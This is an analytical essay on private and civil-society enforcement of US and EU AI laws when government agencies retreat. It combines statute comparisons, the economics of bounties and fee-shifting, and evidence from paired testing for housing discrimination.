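# Independent enforcement of AI rules when governments pull back: private suits, whistleblower rewards, testing and who pays for them

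## Who can enforce AI rules today, and what it means for a government to pull back

Governments regulate artificial intelligence with two main kinds of rules. Safety rules require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Fairness rules bind employers, landlords, lenders and others who use software to help decide who gets a job, a flat or a loan. In the United States, most AI-specific rules come from the states, while federal civil rights laws from the 1960s and 1970s cover decisions by software much as they cover decisions by people. In Europe, a single statute, the EU AI Act, covers both kinds.

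Public agencies do most of the enforcing, but an agency can lose interest after an election, or lose its staff or budget, and the rule then remains law without being enforced. The standard American remedy is private enforcement, in which someone other than a government agency enforces a public rule, usually through a lawsuit. Congress passed the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud on the government, in 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union army. Experience since then comes mostly from fraud, water pollution, securities and housing cases, and hardly any of it concerns AI. The results depend a good deal on who decides to bring a case, who collects the money and who can end it.

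### Five routes for outsiders

A person harmed by a violation can sue if the statute gives them that right, known as a private right of action. The injured person decides whether to sue, usually with a lawyer who takes the case for a share of the winnings. Many civil rights and privacy statutes also make a losing defendant pay the successful plaintiff's legal costs, a rule called fee-shifting. Without it, few lawyers would take a claim worth a thousand dollars. No agency can veto a private suit, but a court can dismiss it for lack of standing (in federal court the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused), a contract can force it into private arbitration, and a legislature can take away the right to sue.

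Some statutes let any affected person or group bring a citizen suit to stop a violation, and any penalties usually go to the government. The Clean Water Act of 1972 is the usual model. A group gives the polluter and the regulators sixty days' notice, then asks a court to stop the discharge and impose penalties payable to the US Treasury. If the group wins, it can recover its legal costs but gets no bounty. The government can keep the group out of court by diligently prosecuting the same violation itself.

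In a qui tam suit, a private person, the relator, sues in the government's name for a share of what the suit recovers. Under the False Claims Act, the relator files in secret while the Justice Department investigates. The department then either takes over the case (intervention) or leaves the relator to pursue it alone (declination). The relator generally gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery after an intervention and 25 to 30 percent after a declination. The department can also have the case dismissed over the relator's objection, which gives the government more control over these suits than over the other kinds of lawsuit. The Act covers only false claims on public money, so it might apply to a developer that lies to a federal buyer about its safety testing, but not to one that breaks a safety rule without billing the government.

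In a reward programme, an agency pays a whistleblower part of the penalty that a tip leads to. There is no private lawsuit, and the agency still decides whether to act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known programme and pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the SEC has paid outsiders as well as employees, whereas the AI whistleblower bills in Congress would protect only the people a company pays. If the agency loses interest, the programme gives the tipster nowhere else to take the tip.

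Civil society groups can also look for violations and bring what they find to an agency or a court. Their main tool against discrimination is paired testing, in which they send the same provider two people or applications that match except for one trait and check whether they are treated differently. Groups don't need a government's permission to do this, but it costs money. In housing, much of the money comes from the Fair Housing Initiatives Program (FHIP), through which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds private groups that investigate discrimination. HUD is thus a funding agency, meaning a public body that pays an independent enforcer who may challenge the agency's own work or policy.

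Reid (2026), in *Fair Housing Programs*, counts 32,321 housing discrimination complaints in the United States in 2024. Private fair housing groups handled 74 percent of them, state and local agencies 21 percent, HUD just under 5 percent and the Justice Department 44 complaints. Reid works for the National Fair Housing Alliance, the groups' own association, and a local group's inquiry into a call is less involved than a formal HUD investigation. Even if the private groups' complaints count for much less for these reasons, a large share of complaints already goes to organizations outside government.

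### Who may enforce the main AI rules

Almost none of this machinery has found its way into the new AI statutes. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Public enforcer | Can private people sue? | Other openings for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier safety) | In force since January 2026 | Attorney General | Only certain employees, over retaliation | Anyone may report an incident |
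| New York RAISE Act (frontier safety) | From January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | No | Anyone may report an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 (frontier safety) | Mostly from January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | No; a separate whistleblower law covers retaliation | Yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | From January 1, 2027 | Attorney General | Not under this act; older discrimination claims survive | Notices to people whom a decision harms |
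| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring tools) | City enforcement since July 2023 | City consumer and worker protection department | Not under this law; older discrimination claims survive | Complaints to the city; public summaries of bias audits |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | In force since 2008 | None named in the act | Yes, with fixed damages and legal costs | None needed |
| Federal civil rights laws on jobs, housing and credit | In force | Several federal agencies and the Justice Department | Yes, with legal costs for winners | Complaints and paired testing |
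| EU AI Act | Applies in stages, with some duties delayed | National authorities; European Commission for general-purpose models | No damages claim in the act; approved consumer groups may bring collective suits | Anyone may complain to a national authority |

Only a state attorney general can sue to enforce the American rules on catastrophic risk from AI. Private individuals can sue under older laws on discrimination and biometric privacy, but legislators did not write those laws with frontier models in mind.

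California's statute gives the public little role in enforcement. Penalties run to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General may sue for them, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Members of the public may report a critical safety incident, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

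Employees have a stronger position, though few of them qualify. A "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can sue a frontier developer over retaliation and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. This private right of action does not let the employee sue over the dangerous conduct itself. The statute also exempts incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, so an advocacy group would have little evidence for a case even if it had the right to bring one.

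The New York and Illinois acts expressly disclaim any private right of action, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California's reserves the penalties to the Attorney General without such a disclaimer. That leaves California plaintiffs some room to argue that another state law could support a claim, but this is a weak basis for a lawsuit. New York also cut its maximum penalties before its law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois chose the same lower figures. Local governments can't easily step in either, since California overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General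 Assembly's *SB0315* lets only the state regulate frontier models.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material and publish a redacted report. California has since moved in a similar direction. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one on how outside organisations may assess AI systems for compliance with state law and one that creates a state register of AI auditors. An auditor can expose a violation, but in Illinois the developer picks the auditor, and only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for what the auditor finds.

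Colorado's case is the most instructive, partly because its enforcement budget is public. In May 2026 the state replaced its broad 2024 AI act, which had never taken effect, with a narrower law. The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and public benefits, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care bodies. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the Attorney General alone enforces the law's notice and review duties. Until 2030 the office must normally give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

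The office has also signalled restraint by telling businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind later enforcement decisions, and asked that the rules themselves give businesses more time to prepare. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to consumers, who can't rely on an attorney general's discretion either.

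Individual Coloradans cannot sue companies over the new rights to notice, correction and human review. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes this lack of a private right to sue. But someone who believes that a scoring tool discriminated against them can still sue both its developer and the company that used it under the state's older anti-discrimination act, and a court will divide the fault between the two. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. The new duties may help such plaintiffs, because a company must tell a rejected applicant within thirty days what part the software played, and many people now never learn that software was involved.

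New York City's Local Law 144 has a similar structure. Employers who use automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary of it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces those duties, and the law does not affect job applicants' existing discrimination claims. By contrast, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without written consent. The company owes each person $1,000, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that the person need not show any further harm. In 2024 the legislature limited damages by counting repeated scans of one person only once, but it kept the right to sue.

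The EU AI Act relies mainly on officials for enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of this work, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Anyone may complain to a national authority. The act gives individuals no claim for damages, but approved consumer organisations may seek court orders or compensation for groups of people over breaches of it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementation, so there is less to enforce than under the original timetable.

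### Three ways to pull back

A government can pull back by no longer enforcing a rule itself, by no longer paying others to enforce it, or by trying to block those who still do. Each move removes different ways of enforcing a rule, so a rule may still be enforceable after one move but not after another.

When an agency stops enforcing a law, the law itself does not change. The main federal example is the retreat from disparate impact claims, which allege that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. The plaintiff must show that the practice causes the disparity. The defendant can respond that the practice serves a real business need, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would have served it as well. This is often the only workable claim against software. A tenant-screening model may never receive an applicant's race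 and still reject far more Black applicants because of how it weighs old eviction filings, and there may be no one involved who intended that result.

On April 23, 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing civil rights laws to the extent that they rest on disparate impact. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination, told its staff to close pending charges of this kind by the end of the month. Reid, whose organisation is suing HUD, says officials there refused in 2025 to process valid disparate impact complaints. In May 2026 HUD's secretary, Scott Turner, told senators about the department's general approach to fair housing, saying, "We will continue to enforce the law as written, and nothing else" (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). That would be a weak defence of dropping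 disparate impact, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs keep their rights. When the EEOC closes a charge, it must notify the worker, who then has ninety days to sue. The worker has lost a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records, and must now find a lawyer willing to pay for the statistical analysis. Under some other laws, only the government can act. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers schools, hospitals and other bodies that take federal money, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001 private people have not been able to bring disparate impact claims under it. State frontier AI laws have a similar limit. If California's Attorney General stopped enforcing SB 53, no one else could collect a penalty under it.

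When a government stops paying the organisations that find violations and explain to people that they have a case, injured individuals keep their rights but lose that help. In July 2026, HUD tried to restructure its fair housing grants in a way that would have excluded most of their usual recipients, but a federal judge halted the change in August.

Blocking is the most aggressive of the three because it affects people who need neither the agency's help nor its money. The government can have a qui tam suit dismissed, and it has tried to end a private suit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It can also attack the rule itself. Federal officials have targeted state AI laws this way, so far through orders and proposals, and Congress has passed no statute that overrides those laws. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal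 that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. As of that month, the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York frontier AI laws, and thought Illinois's law was more exposed because it requires audits.

This kind of pressure can work without a court ruling. A federal lawsuit challenged Colorado's original act in 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer while its replacement was pending. Goodwin describes the federal campaign as one of several signs of the concern about overregulation that led legislators to rewrite the law, so the rewrite can't be attributed to federal pressure alone. xAI's own challenge was still pending when the governor signed the replacement, and Davis Wright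 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new law's start date of January 1, 2027.

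## Economic theory: when private enforcers deter violations, and when they hold back

Economists treat a firm's decision to obey a rule as a matter of costs and gains. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 that started the modern literature, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money some other way. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, on this view, but face different costs and benefits. For a firm that cares only about money, it comes down to one line. The firm complies when

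pS > b

where p is the chance that someone catches the violation and makes a sanction stick, S is the size of the sanction, and b is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a firm could save $50,000 by skipping a required test. If it runs a one-in-ten risk of a $1 million fine, it expects to lose $100,000 by skipping the test, so it runs the test. If the risk is one in a hundred, it skips the test. Real firms also worry about customers and headlines, and plenty of them obey out of habit, so the formula understates compliance. But it does show what happens when an agency stops enforcing. S stays on the books and p falls.

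Private enforcers can push p back up, but only if it pays them to act. A case is worth bringing when

w(aS + F) > C

where w is the chance of winning, a is the share of the sanction that the enforcer keeps, F is the legal fees that the enforcer recovers after a win, and C is what the case costs. C covers lawyers and experts, and also anything the enforcer personally stands to lose, such as a job. The two formulas have only S in common. The enforcer's formula leaves out the harm that the violation does, and most of the arguments below start from that gap.

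### Three cases at the same reward share

The figures below are invented for easy arithmetic, except for the $1 million cap and the triple damages, which come from the statutes. In each case the enforcer keeps 25 percent, which is within the award ranges under the SEC's whistleblower program and the False Claims Act.

Suppose a city fines an employer $500 for each day it uses a hiring tool without the required yearly bias audit, which is about where New York City's fines under Local Law 144 start. Suppose also that outsiders could sue for a quarter of the fine, which New York does not allow. After 60 days the fine is $30,000 and the outsider's share is $7,500. A missing audit is easy to prove, so put w at 0.9. The outsider then expects $6,750 from a lawsuit that costs perhaps $40,000, and doesn't sue. If a losing employer must also repay the $40,000, the expected return rises to 0.9 × $47,500,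 or $42,750, which just covers the cost. At a w of 0.8 it would be $38,000, and the outsider would not sue. Fee-shifting therefore makes small cases worth bringing only when they are almost certain to succeed. The employer saves perhaps $20,000 by skipping the audit, so the fine deters it only if p is above two-thirds.

Suppose a frontier developer hides a safety incident. California, New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and none of their frontier AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward. If one of these states copied the SEC's range of 10 to 30 percent, the reward could not exceed $300,000. An engineer who earns $600,000 a year and would need two years to find comparable work stands to lose $1.2 million if the company finds out who reported the incident. If the engineer puts the chance of that at one half, C is $600,000. With an even chance that the state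 acts and collects the full fine, a 25 percent reward has an expected value of only $125,000. Even at 30 percent, the engineer would expect to gain financially from reporting only by putting the risk of exposure below one in eight. Anonymity and protection against retaliation would therefore help more here than a larger percentage. An exact copy of the SEC's scheme would pay nothing for a single first violation, because the fine could not exceed that scheme's $1 million threshold.

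The cap also weakens deterrence directly. If reporting the incident would delay a product launch and cost the developer $5 million, the developer would come out $4 million ahead by keeping quiet, even if it were certain to be fined.

The calculation changes when the false statement is made to a federal buyer. Suppose a company lies about its safety testing to win a $50 million contract for an AI system. The False Claims Act triples the government's loss, so if the system turns out to be worthless, S is $150 million and the relator's share is $37.5 million. If the case costs $2 million, with $1.4 million for lawyers and the same $600,000 of career risk, the relator's expected share is $7.5 million even with a one-in-five chance of winning. A lot depends on how the court measures the loss. If the software mostly works and the court finds it worth $10 million less than the price, S falls to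 $30 million and the expected share to $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the case. The relator would then probably go ahead only if the Justice Department took over the case and most of the work.

| | Missing bias audit | Unreported safety incident | False statement on a federal contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction (S) | $30,000 | $1 million | $150 million |
| Enforcer's 25 percent | $7,500 | $250,000 | $37.5 million |
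| Chance of winning (w) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward | $6,750 | $125,000 | $7.5 million |
| Cost (C) | $40,000 | $600,000 | $2 million |
| Worth bringing? | Only with fee-shifting | No | Yes |

Even if the enforcer kept the whole fine, the expected reward would be $27,000 for the missing audit and $500,000 for the hidden incident, still less than the cost in both cases.

### Paying enforcers the whole fine

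Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, were mainly worried about bribery. An inspector on a salary gains little from a prosecution that would cost the offender a million dollars, so both can profit from a bribe. They proposed that private firms investigate and prosecute, and that a firm that won keep the entire fine, which would leave it no reason to accept less. A firm that lost would pay the defendant's legal costs, which discourages small cases. If D is the defendant's costs, the enforcer now needs w(aS + F) to exceed C + (1 − w)D. With D at $40,000, the audit case must return $44,000 to be worth bringing, but it returns only $42,750 even with fee-shifting.

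Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, recall that England relied for centuries on bounties and on fines that the Crown split with whoever brought the case, and gradually gave this up in the nineteenth century. They thought what they called the over-enforcement theorem gave a good reason for the change. Suppose a violation does $10,000 of harm. If the authorities caught every offender, a $10,000 fine would be right. Catching everyone is expensive, though, so it is cheaper to catch one offender in a hundred and fine that one $1 million. The expected fine is the same, and the state saves on investigators. But private enforcers who keep the fine receive $1 million per catch, so they spend more on finding offenders until the average catch costs them $1 million. They catch far more than one in a hundred, and the high fine that was meant to save money on enforcement leads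 to more of it.

Landes and Posner compared private enforcement with ideal public enforcement, and said they had not shown that private enforcement was worse than what real agencies do. That caveat matters more than the theorem for AI rules, because an agency that has pulled back may be enforcing almost nothing. The theorem also applies only when the fine is well above the harm. The Illinois biometric privacy law may meet that condition, since a company can owe $20 million for unlawfully scanning 20,000 workers who suffer no further harm. A $1 million cap on fines for hiding a catastrophic risk plainly does not meet it.

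Paying private enforcers less than the full fine could restrain them. Tax authorities do this with informers, and when Landes and Posner wrote, the US government paid informers at most 10 percent of the extra tax collected. But a smaller share makes bribery possible again. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (2010), work out when this is a serious problem. If only one enforcer knows about the offence, a reward below the fine leaves room for a deal. In the incident example, any payoff between the $250,000 reward and the $1 million fine leaves both the engineer and the company better off, and it could take the form of a generous severance agreement with a promise of silence. If many people know, paying off one of them achieves little because another can still bring the case. This supports rules that make violations visible, as New York City's public audit summaries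 do.

If the reward exceeds the fine, an enforcer can profit by paying someone to commit the offence. Inside a company this could happen at much lower rewards, since the employee who arranges the violation doesn't pay the fine. For example, an engineer could deliberately miss a reporting deadline and have a friend collect the reward.

Five years after Landes and Posner, the economist Mitchell Polinsky (1979) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*. When a violation does great harm, society wants to deter almost everyone, which leaves few offenders to fine. A public agency can run at a loss, but private enforcers do less or shut down because they have to break even. In Polinsky's numerical example, catching every offender would cost a quarter of society's wealth. Competing private enforcers in the example never catch more than three-quarters of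 offenders, however great the harm, and a private monopolist never catches more than three-eighths. A public agency would catch everyone if the harm were large enough. Paying competing enforcers a bounty that differs from the fine can bring enforcement up to the right level, but this does not work on a monopolist, who loses business with every offender deterred.

Polinsky's result seems to be the better guide for frontier AI, since the potential harm is enormous and the fines are small. In the model, though, the offender's wealth limits fines. The $1 million cap is far below what a leading AI company could pay, so legislators could raise it.

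### Whether private suits can replace public enforcement

Some violations are easier for private people to find. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, and a right to sue makes use of that knowledge. Where victims can't tell who harmed them, public enforcement usually makes more sense. Rewards could draw in other private investigators, but they would duplicate one another's searches, and none could recover the cost of building a shared database. Most algorithmic discrimination is hard for private people to find, since a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated other people.

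Even victims who know exactly what happened may not sue when suing would benefit society. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives an example in which an accident costs the victim $1,000, suing costs $3,000 and defending costs $2,000. By spending $10 on precautions, the injurer could cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so the injurer takes no precautions and expected accident losses are $100. If victims always sued, the injurer would spend the $10, and the total expected cost, including legal costs, would be $70. In Shavell's opposite example, a victim who has lost $10,000 will spend $3,000 on a suit even if no precaution could have prevented the accident, so the suits deter nothing. There can therefore be too many lawsuits or too few, and one can't tell which without knowing how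 much the suits change behaviour.

Suppose an agency catches 30 percent of violations and private enforcers independently catch 20 percent. Together they catch 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent, so a violator facing a $1 million sanction expects to lose $440,000. If the agency stops enforcing, the expected loss falls to $200,000, or to $100,000 if half of the private cases grew out of the agency's investigations. Private suits could replace the agency only if something in the enforcer's formula improved. The agency's departure improves nothing in the formula and probably raises C, because plaintiffs then have to find the evidence themselves.

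More violations make violators easier to find, which is the best theoretical reason to expect private enforcers to step in. But in Landes and Posner's model, if offences rise by 20 percent while the fine stays the same, private enforcement also grows by 20 percent, so the chance of catching any one offender doesn't change. Private enforcers keep pace with the extra violations, but they don't replace the enforcement the agency no longer does.

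Legal scholars who study how public and private enforcement work together also tend to see them as complements. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, a study of more than eighty such courts inside US agencies, finds that the agencies rarely enforce on their own, and that private parties may have rights to file complaints in these courts. So when an agency retreats, private parties may also lose a place to bring cases. *Public-Private Co-Enforcement Litigation* describes another way both kinds of enforcement can weaken at once. Federal courts have shut out many private plaintiffs by enforcing more arbitration clauses and demanding more detailed complaints, while a political campaign has tried to curb the agencies that scholars had asked to fill the gap.

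### Trivial suits, nuisance settlements and policy coherence

Critics of private enforcement object that people who sue for money bring cases that shouldn't be brought. Legislators write rules broadly to avoid loopholes, and officials compensate by ignoring harmless violations. Landes and Posner mention police who overlook minor traffic offences and building inspectors who overlook code violations when enforcing the code would stop new construction. A private enforcer has no reason to ignore harmless violations. If an employer posts its bias audit a week late and the law sets a daily fine, someone could make money by suing over the delay.

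A suit can be profitable even when it has almost no chance of winning. Suppose a claim against a software vendor has a 5 percent chance of winning $500,000 and would cost $100,000 to take to trial. Its expected recovery is $25,000, less than the cost of trial, so by the enforcer's formula no one should bring it. But filing costs only $5,000, and the vendor would have to spend $60,000 to answer the complaint and hand over documents. The vendor would rather settle for $30,000, which leaves the plaintiff $25,000 ahead. Such settlements weaken deterrence. If a firm that breaks the rule has a chance p of having to pay S, and a firm that obeys it has a chance q of having to pay the same sum, obeying saves a firm only (p − q)S on average. With p at 0.3, q at 0.1 and S at $1 million, the incentive to comply falls from $300,000 to $200,000.

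Landes and Posner replied to a related worry, that private enforcers would frame the innocent, by arguing that spending money to prove something false is normally a poor investment. That argument doesn't help much against nuisance suits, because the people who file them never expect to prove anything. Dismissing weak claims quickly is a better answer. Making losing plaintiffs pay is too, although it also deters honest small cases, as it did with the missing audit.

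The hardest objection to settle is that a thousand plaintiffs cannot weigh one case against another and keep to a consistent policy, as an agency can. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, would let the responsible agency decide whether private people may sue when the statute is unclear. Engstrom, in a 2013 article on agencies as litigation "gatekeepers", looks at ways for agencies to screen private suits, some much more intrusive than others. Both ideas work well if the agency's leaders want the statute to succeed, but leaders who don't want it enforced could use the same power to block private suits as well.

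Landes and Posner's own paper contains a reply to the coherence objection. Officials who can ignore some violations can also single out particular violators, and the paper cites disclosures that the US government had at times enforced the tax laws more harshly against the ruling party's opponents. Private enforcers would go after anyone worth suing. Public lawyers also care about money. Lemos and Minzner (2014) ask why agencies pursue record penalties when their staff earn the same salary either way. Much of the disagreement is about whose policy should count. When private plaintiffs bring disparate impact claims that the current administration would rather see dropped, they undermine its policy but apply the statute that Congress passed.

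### When the enforcer depends on the agency's money

Many civil society groups sue for the sake of the cause and live on grants, which adds a cost that ordinary plaintiffs don't have. Suppose a funding agency supplies a share g of a group's yearly budget B, and that filing an unwelcome case raises by d the chance that the agency withdraws the money. Filing then costs the group a further dgB, and the case is worth bringing only when

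w(aS + F) > C + dgB

Suppose a group has a budget of $1 million, 60 percent of it from the agency, and d is 0.1. The extra cost of filing is $60,000. The group risks its grant whether it wins or loses, because the agency can take offence at the filing itself. If a case costs $80,000 and would bring in $200,000 in fees and damages if won, a group with no agency money would file if it had better than a 40 percent chance of winning. The funded group needs better than 70 percent. It drops the cases in between, which will often test a new legal theory or a new kind of software, where nobody yet knows what a court will say.

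The size of d depends on whom the group sues. A case against an ordinary landlord probably leaves it near zero, so the group files as freely as anyone. A case against the agency itself, or under a rule that the agency has disowned, might raise d to 0.5. The extra cost is then $300,000, more than the whole case could bring in, so the group would not sue even if it were sure to win. Under the model, a funded group will keep up its routine work but hold back from the cases where a check on the agency is most needed.

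In this model, bigger groups are no more willing to sue, because the threat grows with the grant and doesn't depend on the value of the case. A group with a $5 million budget and the same 60 percent share would face a $300,000 penalty even at a d of 0.1. Cutting g from 60 percent to 20 percent removes two-thirds of the penalty. Commitment to the cause also makes a group more willing to sue. If it values a win at an extra $200,000 for its own sake, it needs a 20 percent chance of winning to file without agency money and a 35 percent chance with it.

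The term d counts only the added risk from bringing the case. If the agency has already decided to cut the grant, d is zero and the group has nothing to lose by suing over the cut or anything else, though it has less money to sue with. Threats therefore change which cases a group brings, while cuts reduce how many it can afford. HUD's attempt to restructure its grants in 2026 looks more like a cut, though groups that kept their money may well have taken it as a threat.

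The caution would be hard for outsiders to spot, because a group that drops its uncertain cases wins a larger share of the cases it files. If possible cases were spread evenly by their chance of winning, the unfunded group in the example would file those with a 40 to 100 percent chance and win 70 percent of them. The funded group would file only those above 70 percent and win 85 percent, so its win rate would make it look like the better enforcer.

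## Field experiments: paired testing for discrimination in housing and by algorithms

Paired testing provides a record of how the same landlord or software treated someone else, which a rejected applicant usually lacks. Scholars and community groups began sending matched testers to housing agents in the 1950s, and fair housing groups later made this their main way of gathering evidence. The method also works fairly well on software, but only for some AI rules.

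### How a test works

Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, break a research test into six steps. The organisers pick testers who can pass as ordinary homeseekers. They train the testers to ask about an advertised home and then about anything similar. They draw a random sample of advertisements. For each advertisement, they match two testers, say one Black and one white, and assign both an income and a household that would qualify them for the home. The testers contact the agent separately, usually in random order and far enough apart in time not to arouse suspicion. Each tester then fills in a form on what the agent told and showed them, without speaking to the other tester, and a manager reviews it with them.

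The order of the testers' visits matters. In the first national study, in 1977, Black testers always went first in the rental tests, so if someone rented an apartment between the two visits, only the white tester could find it gone.

Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) explain in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* that a research study needs a representative sample and a rigid script because it combines results from hundreds of landlords. By contrast, an enforcement group tests a landlord it suspects of discriminating, sometimes several times. It lets testers react to what happens and asks them for a detailed account instead of a checklist. It also usually assigns the minority tester slightly better finances, so that the landlord can't blame any difference in treatment on money.

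### Why one pair can support a complaint but not a rate

Suppose a Black tester visits at ten and the manager says that nothing is available. At noon, the manager shows two apartments to a white tester with a slightly lower income. That can be enough for a complaint, because the claim concerns what this manager did that day, and both testers can testify about their visits. The manager may answer that two tenants gave notice at eleven. If a second pair gets the same result a week later, that answer becomes hard to believe.

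One pair of testers has been enough in practice. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) describes two Bronx housing cooperatives that made buyers supply three references from existing shareholders. New York's Fair Housing Justice Center, where Freiberg worked, sent a Black couple and a white couple to the same agent, and they had dozens of contacts with her over two months. After the resulting lawsuit, the agent had to give up her licence and the cooperatives dropped the requirement.

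Estimating how common discrimination is takes far more tests, because people also get different treatment for innocent reasons. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross 2015) reports results for Black and white renters from the latest of HUD's four national studies. Agents told both testers of the same number of available homes in 54.1 percent of tests, told the white tester of more homes in 27.5 percent, and told the Black tester of more in 18.5 percent. The 27.5 percent is the gross measure of discrimination, and subtracting the 18.5 percent gives the net measure, 9.0 percentage points.

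Subtracting the 18.5 percent assumes that it reflects chance, such as an apartment being rented between the two visits or an agent being in a hurry. If so, chance should favour white testers about as often and account for two-thirds of the cases in which they did better. The gross measure therefore overstates discrimination. The net measure understates it if some agents favour Black testers, for instance by keeping white customers away from certain buildings.

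To see whether a gap could be luck, statisticians look only at the pairs that came out differently. If the white tester did better in b pairs and the Black tester in c pairs, McNemar's test computes

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

When there is no real difference, the result exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. At the 2012 rates, 100 tests would give a b of about 28, a c of about 18 and a result of 1.8, which is too low to rule out luck. With 400 tests, b would be 110, c would be 74 and the result would be 6.7, which would be convincing. A group needs around 240 tests to have an even chance of a result above 3.84.

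Enforcement groups test a suspected landlord more than once because a single result could be due to luck. If luck alone puts the white tester ahead in 18.5 percent of tests, and each visit is independent, it will do so in three straight tests of the same landlord less than 1 percent of the time.

### What HUD's national studies found

The 2012 study covered 28 metropolitan areas with 8,047 paired tests, 4,838 for rentals and 3,209 for home sales, according to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). Agents told minority testers about fewer homes, and showed them fewer, than they did equally qualified white testers, but rarely refused to meet them or claimed to have nothing available. The table gives the size of these gaps.

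| Testers | Renters: told about | Renters: shown | Buyers: told about | Buyers: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

Discrimination was much cruder in 1977. In 30 percent of that year's tests with Black and white renters, agents told only the white tester that the advertised apartment was available, and the net measure was 19 points. By 2012 those figures had fallen to 5 percent and zero. HUD changed its methods between studies, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

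A renter told that nothing is available may become suspicious, but renters don't notice an apartment that an agent never mentions. Turner and colleagues concluded that enforcement should not rely mainly on complaints, and urged HUD to have the groups it funds do more testing on their own initiative, particularly in home sales.

The estimates are probably too low. All the testers were clearly well qualified, but many real applicants are only marginally qualified, and other research has found more discrimination against them. Agents also treated Black and Asian testers worse when their race was easy to recognise from name, voice or appearance. This matters for tests of software, which often has only a name from which to infer race.

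HUD has also paid for tests by e-mail. In 2013 it published a study of 6,833 of them in 50 housing markets, in which each landlord received e-mails from a same-sex couple and a heterosexual couple. The heterosexual couple did better in 15.9 percent of the tests with gay men and 15.6 percent of those with lesbians. The gaps were smaller after subtracting the tests in which the same-sex couple did better, and only the gap for gay men was statistically significant.

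### Objections to testing

Testers lie to agents and waste their time. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), the federal appeals court in Chicago called the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination". It also said that tests help honest landlords by quickly disposing of false accusations. Testers may not legally put false information in a rental or loan application, so housing tests stop before the final decision and miss any discrimination at that stage.

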